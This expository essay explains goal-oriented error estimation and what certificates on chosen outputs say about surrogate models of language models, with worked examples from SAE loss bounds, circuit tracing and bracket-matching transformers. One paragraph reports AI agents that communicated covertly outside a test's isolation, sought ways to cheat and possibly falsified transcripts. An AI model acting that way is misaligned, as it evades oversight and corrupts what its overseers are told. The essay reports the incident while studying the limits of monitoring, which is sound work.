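# What a surrogate certified on chosen outputs says about unforeseen behaviour

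## Surrogates, quantities of interest and what a certificate covers

A surrogate is a simpler model that people study or run in place of a complicated one, called the full model. The full model is the system whose behaviour matters, but it may take hours to run or be too large for anyone to understand. A surrogate differs from its full model somewhere, so its users need to know by how much. Goal-oriented error estimation is a group of methods from numerical analysis for estimating the error in one chosen number at a time.

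An engineer designing a motor housing might use a finite-element model, which divides the housing into small cells and solves the heat conduction equation for the temperature at, say, a million points. The engineer can run this model once but not for ten thousand candidate designs, and so builds a reduced model with twenty unknowns that stays close to the full model over the expected range of heat loads. The design depends on the temperature at one bolt. That temperature is a quantity of interest, or output, meaning a number that somebody has decided to care about and that follows from the full model's solution. Prudhomme and Oden (1999), in *On goal-oriented error estimation for elliptic problems*, give the temperature or stress at a critical point as typical cases, and *Signed QoI Gaps for Goal-Oriented Error Estimation* (2026) lists a drag coefficient, an average over part of the domain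 and a flux through an interface.

Research on neural networks has a similar arrangement. The full model is a trained network, such as a language model with billions of parameters, and the surrogate is a stand-in that a person can inspect. The surrogate can be a copy of the network in which a sparse autoencoder rewrites the internal activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. It can also be a circuit, a subset of the network's components that researchers claim produces its behaviour on one task. The output might be the average loss in predicting the next word over a body of text, or the share of requests that the model answers with instructions for making a poison.

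A certificate is a bound on the surrogate's error in a stated quantity under stated conditions, either proven outright or valid with high probability. For example, it might guarantee that the reduced model's bolt temperature is within half a degree of the finite-element model's for any heat load in a given range. The bolt temperature is then a certified output, while the temperature of a gasket ten centimetres away is an unnamed output if nobody listed it. The guarantee covers only the difference between the two models. Checking whether the finite-element model matches a real motor requires validation against experiment.

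### The error in one chosen output

In the 1970s, analysts estimated errors in global norms, according to *A Posteriori Single- and Multi-Goal Error Control and Adaptivity* (Endtmayer, Langer and colleagues, 2024). A norm condenses a whole function into one number for its size, so such an estimate controls the entire solution at once. Prudhomme and Oden objected that the usual choice, the energy norm, gives engineers very little relevant information when a simulation has a specific purpose. *Worst-case multi-objective error estimation and adaptivity* (van Brummelen, Zhuk and van Zwieten, 2016) credits the remedy to Becker and Rannacher, Oden and Prudhomme, and a group around Giles and Süli, and adds that Johnson, Eriksson and Hansbo had already used dual solutions in error estimates. Becker and Rannacher's survey, *An optimal control approach to a posteriori error estimation* (2001), presents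 the approach as the dual-weighted residual method. Prudhomme and Oden called it goal-oriented error estimation and kept that name in *Goal-oriented error estimation and adaptivity for the finite element method* (2001).

The central identity takes a few lines of linear algebra. Let the full model be a system of N linear equations,

Ku = f,

where the vector u holds the N unknown temperatures, the matrix K describes how heat flows between neighbouring points, and f holds the heat supplied at each point. The surrogate supplies an approximate solution ũ. Its error is e = u − ũ, and nobody can compute e without first solving the full model. What anyone can compute is the residual,

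r = f − Kũ,

the amount by which ũ fails to satisfy the full equation. Substituting Ku for f gives r = Ku − Kũ = Ke. The residual is therefore the error after K has acted on it.

Now let the output be J(u) = lᵀu, where the vector l picks out one temperature or averages several. The surrogate's error in this output is J(u) − J(ũ) = lᵀe, which still contains the unknown e. To remove it, solve one auxiliary system, the dual or adjoint problem:

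Kᵀz = l.

Then lᵀe = (Kᵀz)ᵀe = zᵀKe = zᵀr, and so

J(u) − J(ũ) = zᵀr.

The right-hand side contains the residual and the dual solution but not the unknown error. Each entry of z is a weight equal to how much one unit of residual at that point shifts the output.

For example, let the temperatures at two points on a rod satisfy 2u₁ − u₂ = 1 and −u₁ + 2u₂ = 1, with the solution u = (1, 1), and let the surrogate return ũ = (0.9, 0.8). The residual is r = (0, 0.3), so ũ satisfies the first equation exactly, but the temperature at the first point is still wrong by 0.1. The dual problem for that temperature has the solution z = (2/3, 1/3), which gives zᵀr = 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.1. The error at the first point comes entirely from the residual at the second, so checking only the residual at the first point would have missed it.

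Prudhomme and Oden derive the identity for functions rather than vectors. The full equation is B(u, v) = F(v) for every test function v, where B is a symmetric positive-definite bilinear form and F is the load. For an approximate solution ũ with error e = u − ũ, the residual is R(v) = F(v) − B(ũ, v), which equals B(e, v). For a linear output L, they define the influence function w, or dual solution, by B(v, w) = L(v) for every v. Choosing v = e gives L(e) = B(e, w) = R(w), so the error in the output is the residual applied to the dual solution.

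The identity is exact, but z or w is as hard to compute as u itself. A standard finite-element solution makes the residual vanish on every function in its own approximation space, so a dual solution computed in that same space gives an error estimate of zero whatever the true error is. Practitioners therefore compute the dual solution in a richer space, which takes more computation. Endtmayer, Langer and Wick (2018), in *Two-side a posteriori error estimates for the DWR method*, assume that the richer space reduces the error in the output to at most a fraction b of the surrogate's, with b below one. They show that the true error then lies between 1/(1 + b) and 1/(1 − b) times the computable estimate. With b = 0.5, it lies between two thirds of the estimate and twice the estimate. They know of no proof of the assumption for general outputs. For nonlinear equations the identity also has a remainder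 term, cubic in the errors of the two solutions, that much of the literature neglects.

Prudhomme and Oden derive bounds differently. They rewrite L(e) as ¼‖se + ε/s‖² − ¼‖se − ε/s‖², where ε is the error in the influence function and s is a scaling factor, and then bound each energy norm from above and below. Even here, the computable upper bounds hold relative to a finer finite-element solution and may not hold for the exact one. An engineer given a "certified" result has reason to ask which of these assumptions the certificate relies on.

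### Errors that leave the output unchanged

van Brummelen and colleagues state the premise of all this plainly: interest is restricted to one output, and the remaining details of the solution do not matter. When the premise fails, the certificate can be entirely correct and of no help.

Take steady heat conduction in a rod of length one, −u″ = f on the interval from 0 to 1, with both ends at temperature zero. Let the certified output be the mean temperature, and suppose that the surrogate's error is

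e(x) = A sin(2πx).

The surrogate is then too cold on the left half of the rod and too hot on the right half by the same amounts, so the mean error is zero for every A. The error is largest a quarter of the way in from either end, where its size is A. A certificate on the mean gives an error of zero whether A is a thousandth of a degree or a thousand degrees.

In the identity, the residual is −e″ = 4π²A sin(2πx), which is large, peaking at about 39.5A. The dual problem for the mean is −z″ = 1, with the solution z(x) = x(1 − x)/2. This weight is symmetric about the middle of the rod and the residual is antisymmetric, so the integral of their product, which is the error in the mean, is zero. If the engineer had chosen the temperature at x = 1/4 as the output, the dual solution would have been a tent with its peak at that point, and the same residual would have given an error of exactly A. The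 residual therefore contains evidence of a large error, but that evidence cancels when the residual is weighted for the mean. Endtmayer and colleagues face the same obstacle in their theory. Since the error in a goal functional can be zero while the solution is wrong, they cannot expect a positive lower bound for general outputs.

Certifying more outputs still leaves many possible errors undetected. If k linear outputs are the rows of a k × N matrix M, the errors in those outputs are Me. The vectors e with Me = 0 form a space of dimension at least N − k, and an error from that space changes none of the k outputs, however large it is. For the finite-element model with a million unknowns, this space has at least 999,980 dimensions when twenty outputs are certified.

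By the same algebra, a certificate extends to a linear output it does not name only if that output is a weighted sum of the certified ones. The error in the new output is then at most the sum of the certified error bounds, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. Otherwise, some direction of error changes the new output but none of the certified ones, and the certificate does not limit error in that direction. For example, error bounds on the temperatures at the two ends of a beam give a bound on the error in their average, but not on the error in the temperature at the middle.

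The certificate does not logically rule out large hidden errors, but that does not make them likely. A competent solver may seldom produce an error that cancels so neatly, and experience with a class of problems can justify confidence that the certificate alone does not. An engineer who still has the full equation and the residual can also certify the gasket temperature by solving one more dual problem, but only if somebody first thinks of the gasket.

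### Bounding the whole error at once

Numerical analysts have a fallback that does not depend on a list. Suppose that K cannot shrink any vector by too much, in the sense that ‖Kv‖ ≥ α‖v‖ for every v and some positive number α, the stability constant. Since r = Ke, it follows that ‖r‖ ≥ α‖e‖, or

‖e‖ ≤ ‖r‖/α.

If the residual r is small and the stability constant α is not too small, the error e cannot be large anywhere. For any linear output l, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives |lᵀe| ≤ ‖l‖‖r‖/α. The derivation does not require l to be chosen beforehand, so the bound also applies to an output someone thinks of a year later, provided they can compute ‖l‖.

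An analyst can measure the size of an error e on the rod by its slope, using the square root of the integral of (e′)². In this norm the stability constant is one, and the error A sin(2πx) has size √2πA, about 4.44A, which the analyst can compute from the residual. The resulting bound on the error in the mean temperature is 1.28A, although the true error is zero. The bound on the temperature error at any point of the rod is at most 2.22A, and the largest true error is A. The fallback bound is therefore looser than the goal-oriented estimate for the chosen output, but it detects the error that the goal-oriented estimate missed.

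Builders of reduced models rely on such bounds. *Basic Ideas and Tools for Projection-Based Model Reduction* (2019) describes the usual procedure, in which a computationally intensive preparatory stage is followed by a fast stage that returns an approximate solution and an error bound for each new parameter value. The bound is the norm of the residual divided by a lower bound on the coercivity constant, which is the stability constant for this class of equations. The fast stage recomputes the residual for every new heat load or material, so the user does not have to extrapolate from previously tested loads.

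*Goal-oriented error estimation for the reduced basis method* (2013) derives an error bound for a linear output from the error bound for the whole solution, and reports that such a bound is well known to be very pessimistic. Becker and Rannacher's survey similarly says that error bounds in global norms involve stability constants that are usually unknown, and that in most applications these bounds are of little use for the physical quantities of interest. In *Randomized Residual-Based Error Estimators for Parametrized Equations*, Smetana, Zahm and Patera (2018) say that even a lower bound on the constant generally takes a lot of computation and can itself be pessimistic. Their own estimator uses random dual problems to avoid needing the constant.

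The fallback is also limited to continuous linear outputs, those that change little when the error is small in the chosen norm. The guarantee covers every output in this class, and the choice of norm determines the class. The temperature at a single point qualifies in one dimension, as on the rod, but may not in two or three, because a solution with finite energy need not have a well-defined value at every point. Prudhomme and Oden get around this by averaging the solution over a small neighbourhood of the point.

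### From equations to networks

The fallback works because checking a candidate solution against an equation takes far less computation than solving the equation. Trained networks usually lack a check that saves this much computation. This claim rests on an argument about how networks compute, not a theorem.

For a single input, one can write a network as a system of equations, one for each layer, and substitute the surrogate's activations to obtain a residual. The dual problem amounts to backpropagation, the standard procedure for finding how an output depends on each activation. But evaluating all the layers takes about as much computation as running the network, which would allow a direct comparison of its output with the surrogate's. Each new input requires the same work again. Training supplies another kind of equation, since it drives the gradient of the training loss towards zero,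 but that condition concerns an average over the training data and doesn't limit what the network does with a new type of prompt.

A stability constant is no easier to obtain. The obvious candidate is the product, over all layers, of the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a difference between two activations. If each of fifty layers can double a difference, the product is about 10¹⁵, which gives a valid bound but one too large to be useful. Networks designed to keep these factors small would be an exception. *Neural network guided adjoint computations in dual weighted residual error estimation* (2021) does use neural networks in goal-oriented estimation, but they approximate the dual solution of a differential equation, so they are part of the certification method and are not themselves being certified.

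The vocabulary of outputs and errors does carry over, again by analogy. Write p(y|x) for the probability that the full model gives response y to input x, and q(y|x) for the surrogate's probability. What corresponds to the solution u is the entire function p, over all inputs. The error is the difference p − q. An output is a functional, a rule that turns a whole function into one number. To express the probability of a hazardous response, choose a set H of hazardous responses and a distribution D of inputs, and define

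J(p) = the average, over inputs x from D, of the sum of p(y|x) over all y in H.

This functional is linear in p, so the argument about unseen errors applies to it directly. A surrogate that refuses medical questions too often and chemistry questions too seldom can match the full model's overall refusal rate exactly. An expected loss is also a functional, though often a nonlinear one. The space of possible errors is far larger than in the motor housing, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different prompts of ten tokens. Unlike in the motor housing, the hidden error has a maximum, because a probability cannot be wrong by more than one, but at that maximum the two models disagree completely.

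Something like a norm bound exists here too, but users have to measure it by running both models. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. If the average KL divergence between the two models over D is 0.02, Pinsker's inequality implies that the probability under D of any behaviour definable from inputs and responses, named or not, differs between them by at most 0.1. This bound is too loose to be useful for rare responses. If the full model gives a response once in a million requests, the surrogate could never give it and still satisfy the bound.

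### Three senses of "unanticipated"

People who worry about unanticipated behaviour in a system may mean any of three situations, and evidence that helps with one may not help with the others.

In the mildest case, the quantity could have been measured but nobody listed it. Examples are the gasket temperature and, when the certificate covers only the overall refusal rate, the refusal rate on chemistry questions. A tight bound on the whole error would cover such quantities, as would adding them to the list.

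A certificate can also miss a failure when someone named the quantity but tested it on the wrong inputs. Averages over D, including average KL divergence, give no weight to inputs that D never produces, so a surrogate can score perfectly on them and still fail on a kind of prompt that appears only after release. Checking more outputs does not help if they are all tested on the same inputs. The reduced heat model avoids this problem within its range of validity because its user computes a new residual for each new load.

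The hardest case is a behaviour that nobody knows how to measure. Deception by a language model may be an example. Observers can record a false statement and still have no agreed rule for turning the model's responses into a number that distinguishes deception from a mistake. Without such a rule, or functional, the dual problem has no right-hand side. A norm bound might cover the behaviour in principle, if some continuous functional describes it, but nobody could say how much error in the behaviour the bound allows.

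One incident in July 2026 has elements of all three, although this classification is an inference. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had meant to isolate roughly 1,200 AI agents from one another during a test of hacking skill, but they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a board they had built, which the test was not designed to score. The agents that first looked for ways to cheat had usually been given impossible tasks by mistake. METR, which evaluates AI systems, could not rule out that some agents had falsified their transcripts undetected. It also notes that OpenAI had described such boards in training since May, so the company already knew of the behaviour, although it was new to this test.

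## A certificate for a language model's average loss

Even without an equation to check a surrogate against, one can run the surrogate and the full model on a sample of text and statistically bound their average difference. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) does this for language models. The full model is a language model with fixed weights, and the surrogate is the same model with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) inserted at one layer. The certified output is the full model's average loss in predicting the next token (a word or part of one).

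### The patched proxy

To build the surrogate, they run the model on a text up to the chosen layer, where the activation at each token is a vector h. The SAE's encoder turns h into scores for a dictionary of features, 131,072 of them for Llama-3-8B. They keep the 64 largest scores and set the rest to zero, and the SAE's decoder turns these scores into a reconstruction ĥ. The later layers then run unchanged on ĥ instead of h. The resulting model, which they call the SAE-based proxy, discards h − ĥ, the part of the activation that the SAE does not reconstruct.

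They also define a restricted version of the proxy. Before testing, they run the model on a separate stream of 2.24 million tokens and collect every feature that ranks among the top 64 at least once. The restricted proxy uses only features from this pool. On new text, the top 64 may include a feature from outside the pool, and then the two proxies can give different predictions. The probability of this is the support mismatch, η.

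### A loss with a maximum

If a model gives probability p to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −log₂ p bits. The loss is zero for a certain and correct prediction, one bit for a probability of one half, and grows without limit as p approaches zero. An unlimited loss is a problem for a statistical bound, since one enormous value missing from the sample could shift the true mean by any amount. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal therefore mix every prediction with a uniform guess over the vocabulary of V tokens:

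p̃ = (1 − α)p + α/V, with α = 0.5.

The smoothed loss of a sequence is the average of −log₂ p̃ over its 32 tokens. For Llama-3-8B, with a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, it runs from about 1 bit to about 17.97 bits. Two models' smoothed losses on the same sequence can therefore differ by at most

Δ = log₂(1 + V) ≈ 16.97 bits.

A uniform guess has a loss of log₂ V, which also rounds to 16.97 bits.

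Smoothing makes the bound possible, but it also hides differences between small probabilities. Suppose the full model gives some token a probability of one in a million and the surrogate gives it zero. Their smoothed losses on that token differ by only 0.17 bits, and the difference affects the average only if the token comes next in the test text.

### The terms of the bound

Write R for a model's average smoothed loss over the distribution D of test text. The argument starts from

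R(full model) ≤ R(restricted proxy) + ε + Δη.

The first term on the right is the proxy risk, the restricted proxy's average loss. The second, ε, is the reconstruction-loss gap, which is the absolute difference between the full model's loss and the unrestricted proxy's loss on each sequence, averaged over sequences. The last term allows for support mismatch. With probability η the two proxies may differ, and their losses then differ by at most Δ.

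Nobody knows these three averages exactly, so Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal measure them on N held-out sequences and add a margin for sampling error. The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the mean of N independent measurements in a known range is likely to fall from the true mean. With hats for measured values, the certificate is

R(full model) ≤ R̂(restricted proxy) + ε̂ + Δη̂ + 2Δ√(ln(3/δ)/2N) + Δ√(ln(6/δ)/2N),

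and it holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where they set δ to 0.05.

For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B and 10,000 sequences, the measured proxy risk is 6.206 bits and the mean gap is 0.915. Support mismatch occurs on 0.29% of sequences, which adds 0.049, and the sampling terms add 0.749. The bound is the total, 7.919 bits. The mismatch is this small only because the calibration stream is long. With an eighth as much calibration text, the mismatch rises to 24.7% and the bound to 12.054 bits.

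Llama's measured loss on the test text is 5.289 bits, and applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the full model gives a bound of 5.499 bits from the same 10,000 sequences. Bounding the loss through the SAE is therefore a poor way to find out how well Llama predicts text, and the paper does not recommend it for that. The method is meant to test the SAE, because the resulting bound is low only if the surrogate's loss stays close to the full model's, whereas the direct bound is the same for any SAE.

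The gap term bounds the surrogate's error. The average gap at layer 30 is at most 1.18 bits, including its own sampling margin of 0.26 bits. Unlike with the rod's mean temperature, the absolute value is taken before averaging over sequences, so an excess on one sequence cannot offset a shortfall on another. Errors on different tokens of the same sequence can still cancel.

The loss also depends only on the probability the model assigns to the token that came next. Two models can assign that token the same probability and distribute the rest quite differently over the other 128,000 tokens. And since people wrote the test text, the loss does not measure what either model would write if asked for a poison recipe.

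### What counts as non-vacuous

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call a certificate non-vacuous if it lies below the loss of a uniform guess. They tested three pairs of model and SAE on C4, a large collection of English web text. They also computed a stricter bound, which holds for all feature pools of the same size at once and so includes a term that grows with the number of such pools. They describe it as a stress test that ordinary certification does not require. The last column below gives the first sample size at which the stricter bound became non-vacuous, and the three bounds are given at that sample size. Losses and bounds are in bits.

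| Model | Full model's loss | Restricted proxy's loss | Direct bound | Bound through the SAE | Stricter bound | Uniform guess | Sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 7.189 | 7.385 | 7.617 | 9.179 | 13.962 | 15.617 | 2,000 |
| Gemma-2B | 5.938 | 6.410 | 6.338 | 8.340 | 16.906 | 17.966 | 3,008 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.300 | 6.214 | 5.593 | 8.240 | 16.464 | 16.969 | 5,008 |

All three certificates become non-vacuous with a few thousand short sequences. The larger models need more sequences, but the SAEs and layers also differ between the rows, so the paper warns against attributing the trend to model size.

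A uniform guess is a very weak baseline because it assigns every token in the vocabulary the same probability, whatever the context. The results for different layers of Llama-3-8B show how much error the criterion tolerates. The last column of the next table gives the value the bound would approach with unlimited test data.

| Layer | Mean gap (bits) | Same top token as the full model | Bound with unlimited data (bits) |
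|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.422 | 0.8% | 26.29 |
| 8 | 9.856 | 0.0% | 25.24 |
| 12 | 6.842 | 14.7% | 19.32 |
| 16 | 5.448 | 18.1% | 17.05 |
| 20 | 3.450 | 36.2% | 12.52 |
| 24 | 2.612 | 46.6% | 10.72 |
| 28 | 2.560 | 49.6% | 10.55 |
| 30 | 0.915 | 67.0% | 7.17 |

At layer 20 the certificate is non-vacuous by more than four bits, although the proxy's most likely next token matches the full model's only 36% of the time. With 450,000 sequences, even the stricter bound is non-vacuous at this layer. On HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a described scene, the full model is right 63.4% of the time and the layer-20 proxy 44.1%. At layer 16, where the most likely tokens match 18% of the time, the certificate is vacuous by less than a tenth of a bit and would be non-vacuous without the mismatch term.

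These figures show why the criterion is so lenient. At each of these layers, the proxy's loss exceeds the full model's by almost exactly the gap, so the gap in effect enters the bound twice, once in the proxy risk and once on its own. Ignoring mismatch and sampling error, the bound is about 5.29 + 2ε, where ε is the mean gap. It stays below 16.97 for any mean gap up to 5.8 bits, which is more than the full model's loss.

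KL divergence is a second measure of the same surrogates. At layer 30 the measured average is 1.112 bits. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability that the next token falls in any given set then differs between the two models by at most 0.62 on average. At layer 20 the divergence is 3.868 bits and the bound is above one, so it rules nothing out.

To find out why the early layers do so badly, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal fed both the original and the reconstructed activation forward a few layers at a time and measured how far the results drifted apart. Errors introduced at layers 4 and 8 grew sharply within one or two layers and ended above 11 bits of KL divergence, while errors introduced at layers 24 to 30 started smaller and hardly grew. The size of the reconstruction error at the patched layer is therefore a poor guide to the error in the output, for the same reason that a small residual proves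 little without a good stability constant. The choice of layer made much less difference in GPT-2 Small, so the pattern in Llama does not hold for all models.

The paper uses "faithfulness" to mean "risk-level behavioral fidelity through the SAE proxy". The term does not include any claim about the meaning or causal role of individual features. The paper's conclusion describes the certificate as a criterion for using the SAE as "a cautious interpretive lens, not as a complete notion of explanation quality".

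One of its experiments supports this caution. Randomly reassigning the 64 active scores to other features raised the gap substantially in all three models, so it matters which features the SAE selects. But Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal point out that a dictionary no human could interpret might be just as sensitive to this reassignment. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a related result in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations.

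### How an average dilutes a rare failure

The certified quantity is an average, and an average can stay low while the surrogate fails badly on a small share of inputs. Let g be the gap on one sequence and e its mean over D. Let A be an event of probability p, for example that the sequence comes from a recipe for a poison. Because g is never negative, the sequences in A cannot contribute more than the whole mean:

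p × E[g | A] ≤ e, and so E[g | A] ≤ e/p.

The mean gap within A can therefore be as large as e/p or Δ, whichever is smaller. With e = 0.915, an event covering half of all sequences can have a mean gap of at most 1.83 bits, and one covering a tenth at most 9.15 bits. For an event covering one sequence in a hundred, e/p is 91.5 bits, which exceeds the maximum of 16.97, so the certified mean does not limit the gap.

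The limit disappears at p = e/Δ = 0.915/16.97, or about 5.4%. A mean gap of 0.915 bits is therefore compatible with total disagreement on about 5.4% of sequences, where one model is certain of every next token and the other gives each of those tokens a probability of zero. This is a calculation from the paper's figures, not a result that Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal report. Including the sampling margin for 10,000 sequences raises the share to 6.9%, and at layer 20 the measured gap alone allows 20%.

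Errors this concentrated are unlikely in practice. The layer-30 proxy's top token differs from the full model's a third of the time, which suggests that its errors are spread over much of the text. Testers could also check this without new data by looking at the individual gaps as well as their mean. If none of 10,000 held-out sequences had a gap above five bits, then with 95% confidence fewer than 0.03% of sequences in D would have one, which is a far stronger statement than the mean supports.

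The certificate is still too loose to cover rare hazards. Ruling out total disagreement on an event with a probability of one in a million would require a mean gap below 17 millionths of a bit. Even if every measured gap were zero, the margin from Hoeffding's inequality would become that small only after about 2.4 trillion sequences. A sharper inequality that accounts for how little the measurements vary reduces this to around eleven million.

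All of those sequences would have to come from D, which here is web text. The certificate became vacuous when the test sequences were random tokens. An average also doesn't identify the sequences on which the two models differ most. Finding them would take a search over inputs.

### Exact agreement on one prompt

Researchers who trace circuits handle the surrogate's error differently, by adding it back. Each layer of a typical language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic train a cross-layer transcoder, a network that predicts the outputs of all the MLPs from a small number of active features. They substitute it for the MLPs to produce a replacement model.

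On its own, the replacement model is a rough copy. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement built with the largest transcoder, which has ten million features, matches the original's most likely next token on 50% of test prompts. The test prompts were ones the original completes correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so this figure can't be compared with the 67% for Llama.

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record the transcoder's error at each layer,

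ε = MLP(x) − T(x),

where x is the input to the MLP and T(x) is the transcoder's prediction. They then add ε to the transcoder's output as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, and the factors that rescale the activations. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, apply the method to image generators, and they set out the corresponding substitutions one by one. None of them changes the output on the chosen input.

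The match is exact because T(x) + ε equals MLP(x) for any transcoder. Even a transcoder that always returned zero would match exactly, because the error terms would equal the MLP outputs. Likewise, if Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal had added h − ĥ back to their proxy, the gap would have been zero at every layer, including layer 4, where it is 10.4 bits. Exact agreement on the prompt is therefore no evidence that the transcoder is good. On a different prompt, the stored ε does not equal the transcoder's error, so the two models can diverge. Ameisen and colleagues compare the construction to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point and departs from it further away.

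Exactness does provide a complete account of where one output came from. The researchers choose an output token and draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the error terms. A backward pass from the chosen token then gives each node's contribution. An error term's direct contribution is the error multiplied by the sensitivity of the output at that point. This is analogous to the residual weighted by the dual solution in a goal-oriented estimate, which also concerns one chosen output.

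A complete account of a model's output can still leave out how the model arrived at it. Ameisen and colleagues state that an exact match does not guarantee that the two models use the same mechanisms, and they publish cases in which their graphs fail. In one case, a model answers "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, and the graph traces the answer to a feature for text following "(b)". The graph does not explain how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step happened in the attention patterns, which the method copies from the original model.

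In another case, a user asks for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling and the model refuses. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error terms, so nobody can trace where the refusal came from. The paper attributes this to the unusual prompt, since the transcoder was trained on more typical text. Prompts that lead to unforeseen behaviour may well be unusual in the same way.

One reply to these doubts is to test the graph on the original model. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, discuss an experiment in which Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed a feature for Texas becoming active before the answer "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and put in one for California, the original model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld accept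 this as evidence, because a misleading surrogate would tend to predict effects that don't appear in the original. They argue that the test reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the manipulated features still belong to the transcoder.

The measurements in *Circuit Tracing* fit that assessment. Over 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues compared the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They also disturbed the original model and the local replacement model in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies compounded over further layers.

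The same uneven accuracy appears in a single example. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 for 36 + 59, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last digit. By that logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91. The paper adds that the experimental setup nearly guarantees the direct effect of one feature on the next, so only the effects further along the chain are a real test.

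A second reply is to measure how much of each graph the error terms account for. Ameisen and colleagues define two scores for this. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that runs from the prompt's tokens through features, rather than from error terms. The completeness score gives partial credit for nodes whose inputs come mostly from features or tokens. On one example prompt, which ends "Examiner interviews are available via", the replacement score is 0.61, so error terms account for 39% of the influence on the predicted word, "telephone". The completeness score is 0.80.

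Anyone with access to both models can recompute these scores for every new prompt, like the residual in a reduced heat model. A low score, which we would expect for the scrambled request, is a sign that the surrogate does not explain the model there, even if nobody named the behaviour in advance. A high score is less informative, because the features may account for the output through steps that the original model does not use. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a set of separate transcoders, one for each layer, shows features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder merges such repeated steps, so if this reinforcement also happens in the original model, the cross-layer transcoder's graph omits it.

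## Simplified models that matched on familiar inputs and diverged on new ones

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's certificate became vacuous on random tokens, but few people need a surrogate to be accurate there. They are more likely to fit a surrogate on ordinary inputs and then rely on it for new but sensible inputs that the full model handles well. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024, first posted in 2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues gave an early controlled demonstration that such a surrogate can diverge from the full model on the new inputs. Their models were small enough that they could decide exactly which inputs counted as new.

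### Bracket matching in a two-layer transformer

The main task was to complete sequences of balanced brackets, which form a Dyck language. There were 20 types of bracket, and the nesting depth, or number of brackets open at once, was at most ten. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket and close it with the same type. Friedman and colleagues scored only closing brackets at least ten positions after their opening partners, so a model could not succeed by looking only at nearby brackets.

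The full model was a transformer with two layers, one attention head per layer and hidden vectors of 32 numbers, trained on 200,000 sentences. An attention head compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each earlier position and draws most heavily on the positions whose keys match best. The first head appeared to compute the nesting depth at each position. The second head appeared to use this depth to find the matching opening bracket, and it was the one simplified.

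Each of the three surrogates changed only that head. The first used a singular value decomposition of the keys and queries from 1,000 training sentences. This ranks directions by how much of the vectors' squared size they account for, and the surrogate kept only the top few. The second sorted the same vectors into clusters and replaced each vector with the nearest cluster centre. The third used no data and gave all the attention weight to the earlier position with the highest score, which is known as one-hot attention.

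A sentence's structure is its pattern of opening and closing brackets, regardless of bracket type, so ([]{}) and {()[]} have the same structure. One test set contained new sentences whose structures had appeared in training, and two others contained short and long sentences with unseen structures. A fourth came from a version of the language that allows 20 levels of nesting. The full model was perfect on familiar structures, nearly perfect on unseen ones and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

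### Errors in both directions

The surrogate, with its keys and queries cut from 32 dimensions to four, made the same prediction as the full model on nearly 100% of sentences with familiar structures. The two diverged considerably on unseen structures, although the full model still got almost everything right. Clustering produced the same pattern. Someone who tested only familiar structures would have concluded that four dimensions were enough to explain the head, and would have underestimated what the full model could do.

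The surrogate with one-hot attention closely matched the full model on both familiar and unseen structures. It diverged only on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate than the full model. In many of the full model's errors at these depths, the correct bracket received the most attention, but other positions received enough to make the prediction wrong. One-hot attention removes their influence. The surrogate had passed two tests on unseen structures, but neither showed that it would diverge on deeper nesting.

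Almost any new sentence from the training distribution has a structure that did not appear in training, because the number of possible structures grows so fast with length. Friedman and colleagues also tested such sentences, and the results were nearly identical to those for long unseen structures. A random held-out sample, like the one Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal drew from web text, would therefore have revealed this divergence. The familiar set did not reveal it because it included only structures that recur, which are short, and none of its sentences was longer than 30 tokens. But no sample from the training distribution could have revealed the divergence at depths beyond ten levels, since no training sentence goes that deep.

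### What the simplification discarded

The simplified models preserved whether a bracket's depth was odd or even but blurred the exact depth. On unseen structures, they tended to attend to an earlier bracket whose depth was wrong by an even number of levels. Whether a depth is odd or even is a useful clue because there is always an even number of positions between matching brackets, and it is a prominent feature of the keys and queries. A simplified model with eight dimensions also failed at depths 11 and 12, where the full model succeeded.

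Discarding a small component can change a model's answers on new inputs. Suppose a model computes a + 5b and answers "yes" if the sum is positive. On familiar inputs, a is 1 or −1 and b is 0.1 or −0.1, independently, so a always decides the answer. A surrogate that keeps only a retains 99% of the vectors' squared size and always agrees with the full model. If b is 0.3 or −0.3 on new inputs, 5b outweighs a and the surrogate is wrong half the time, although it retains 92% of the squared size. The decomposition ranks directions by size and does not account for the factor of 5, the kind of weight that a dual solution supplies in goal-oriented estimation.

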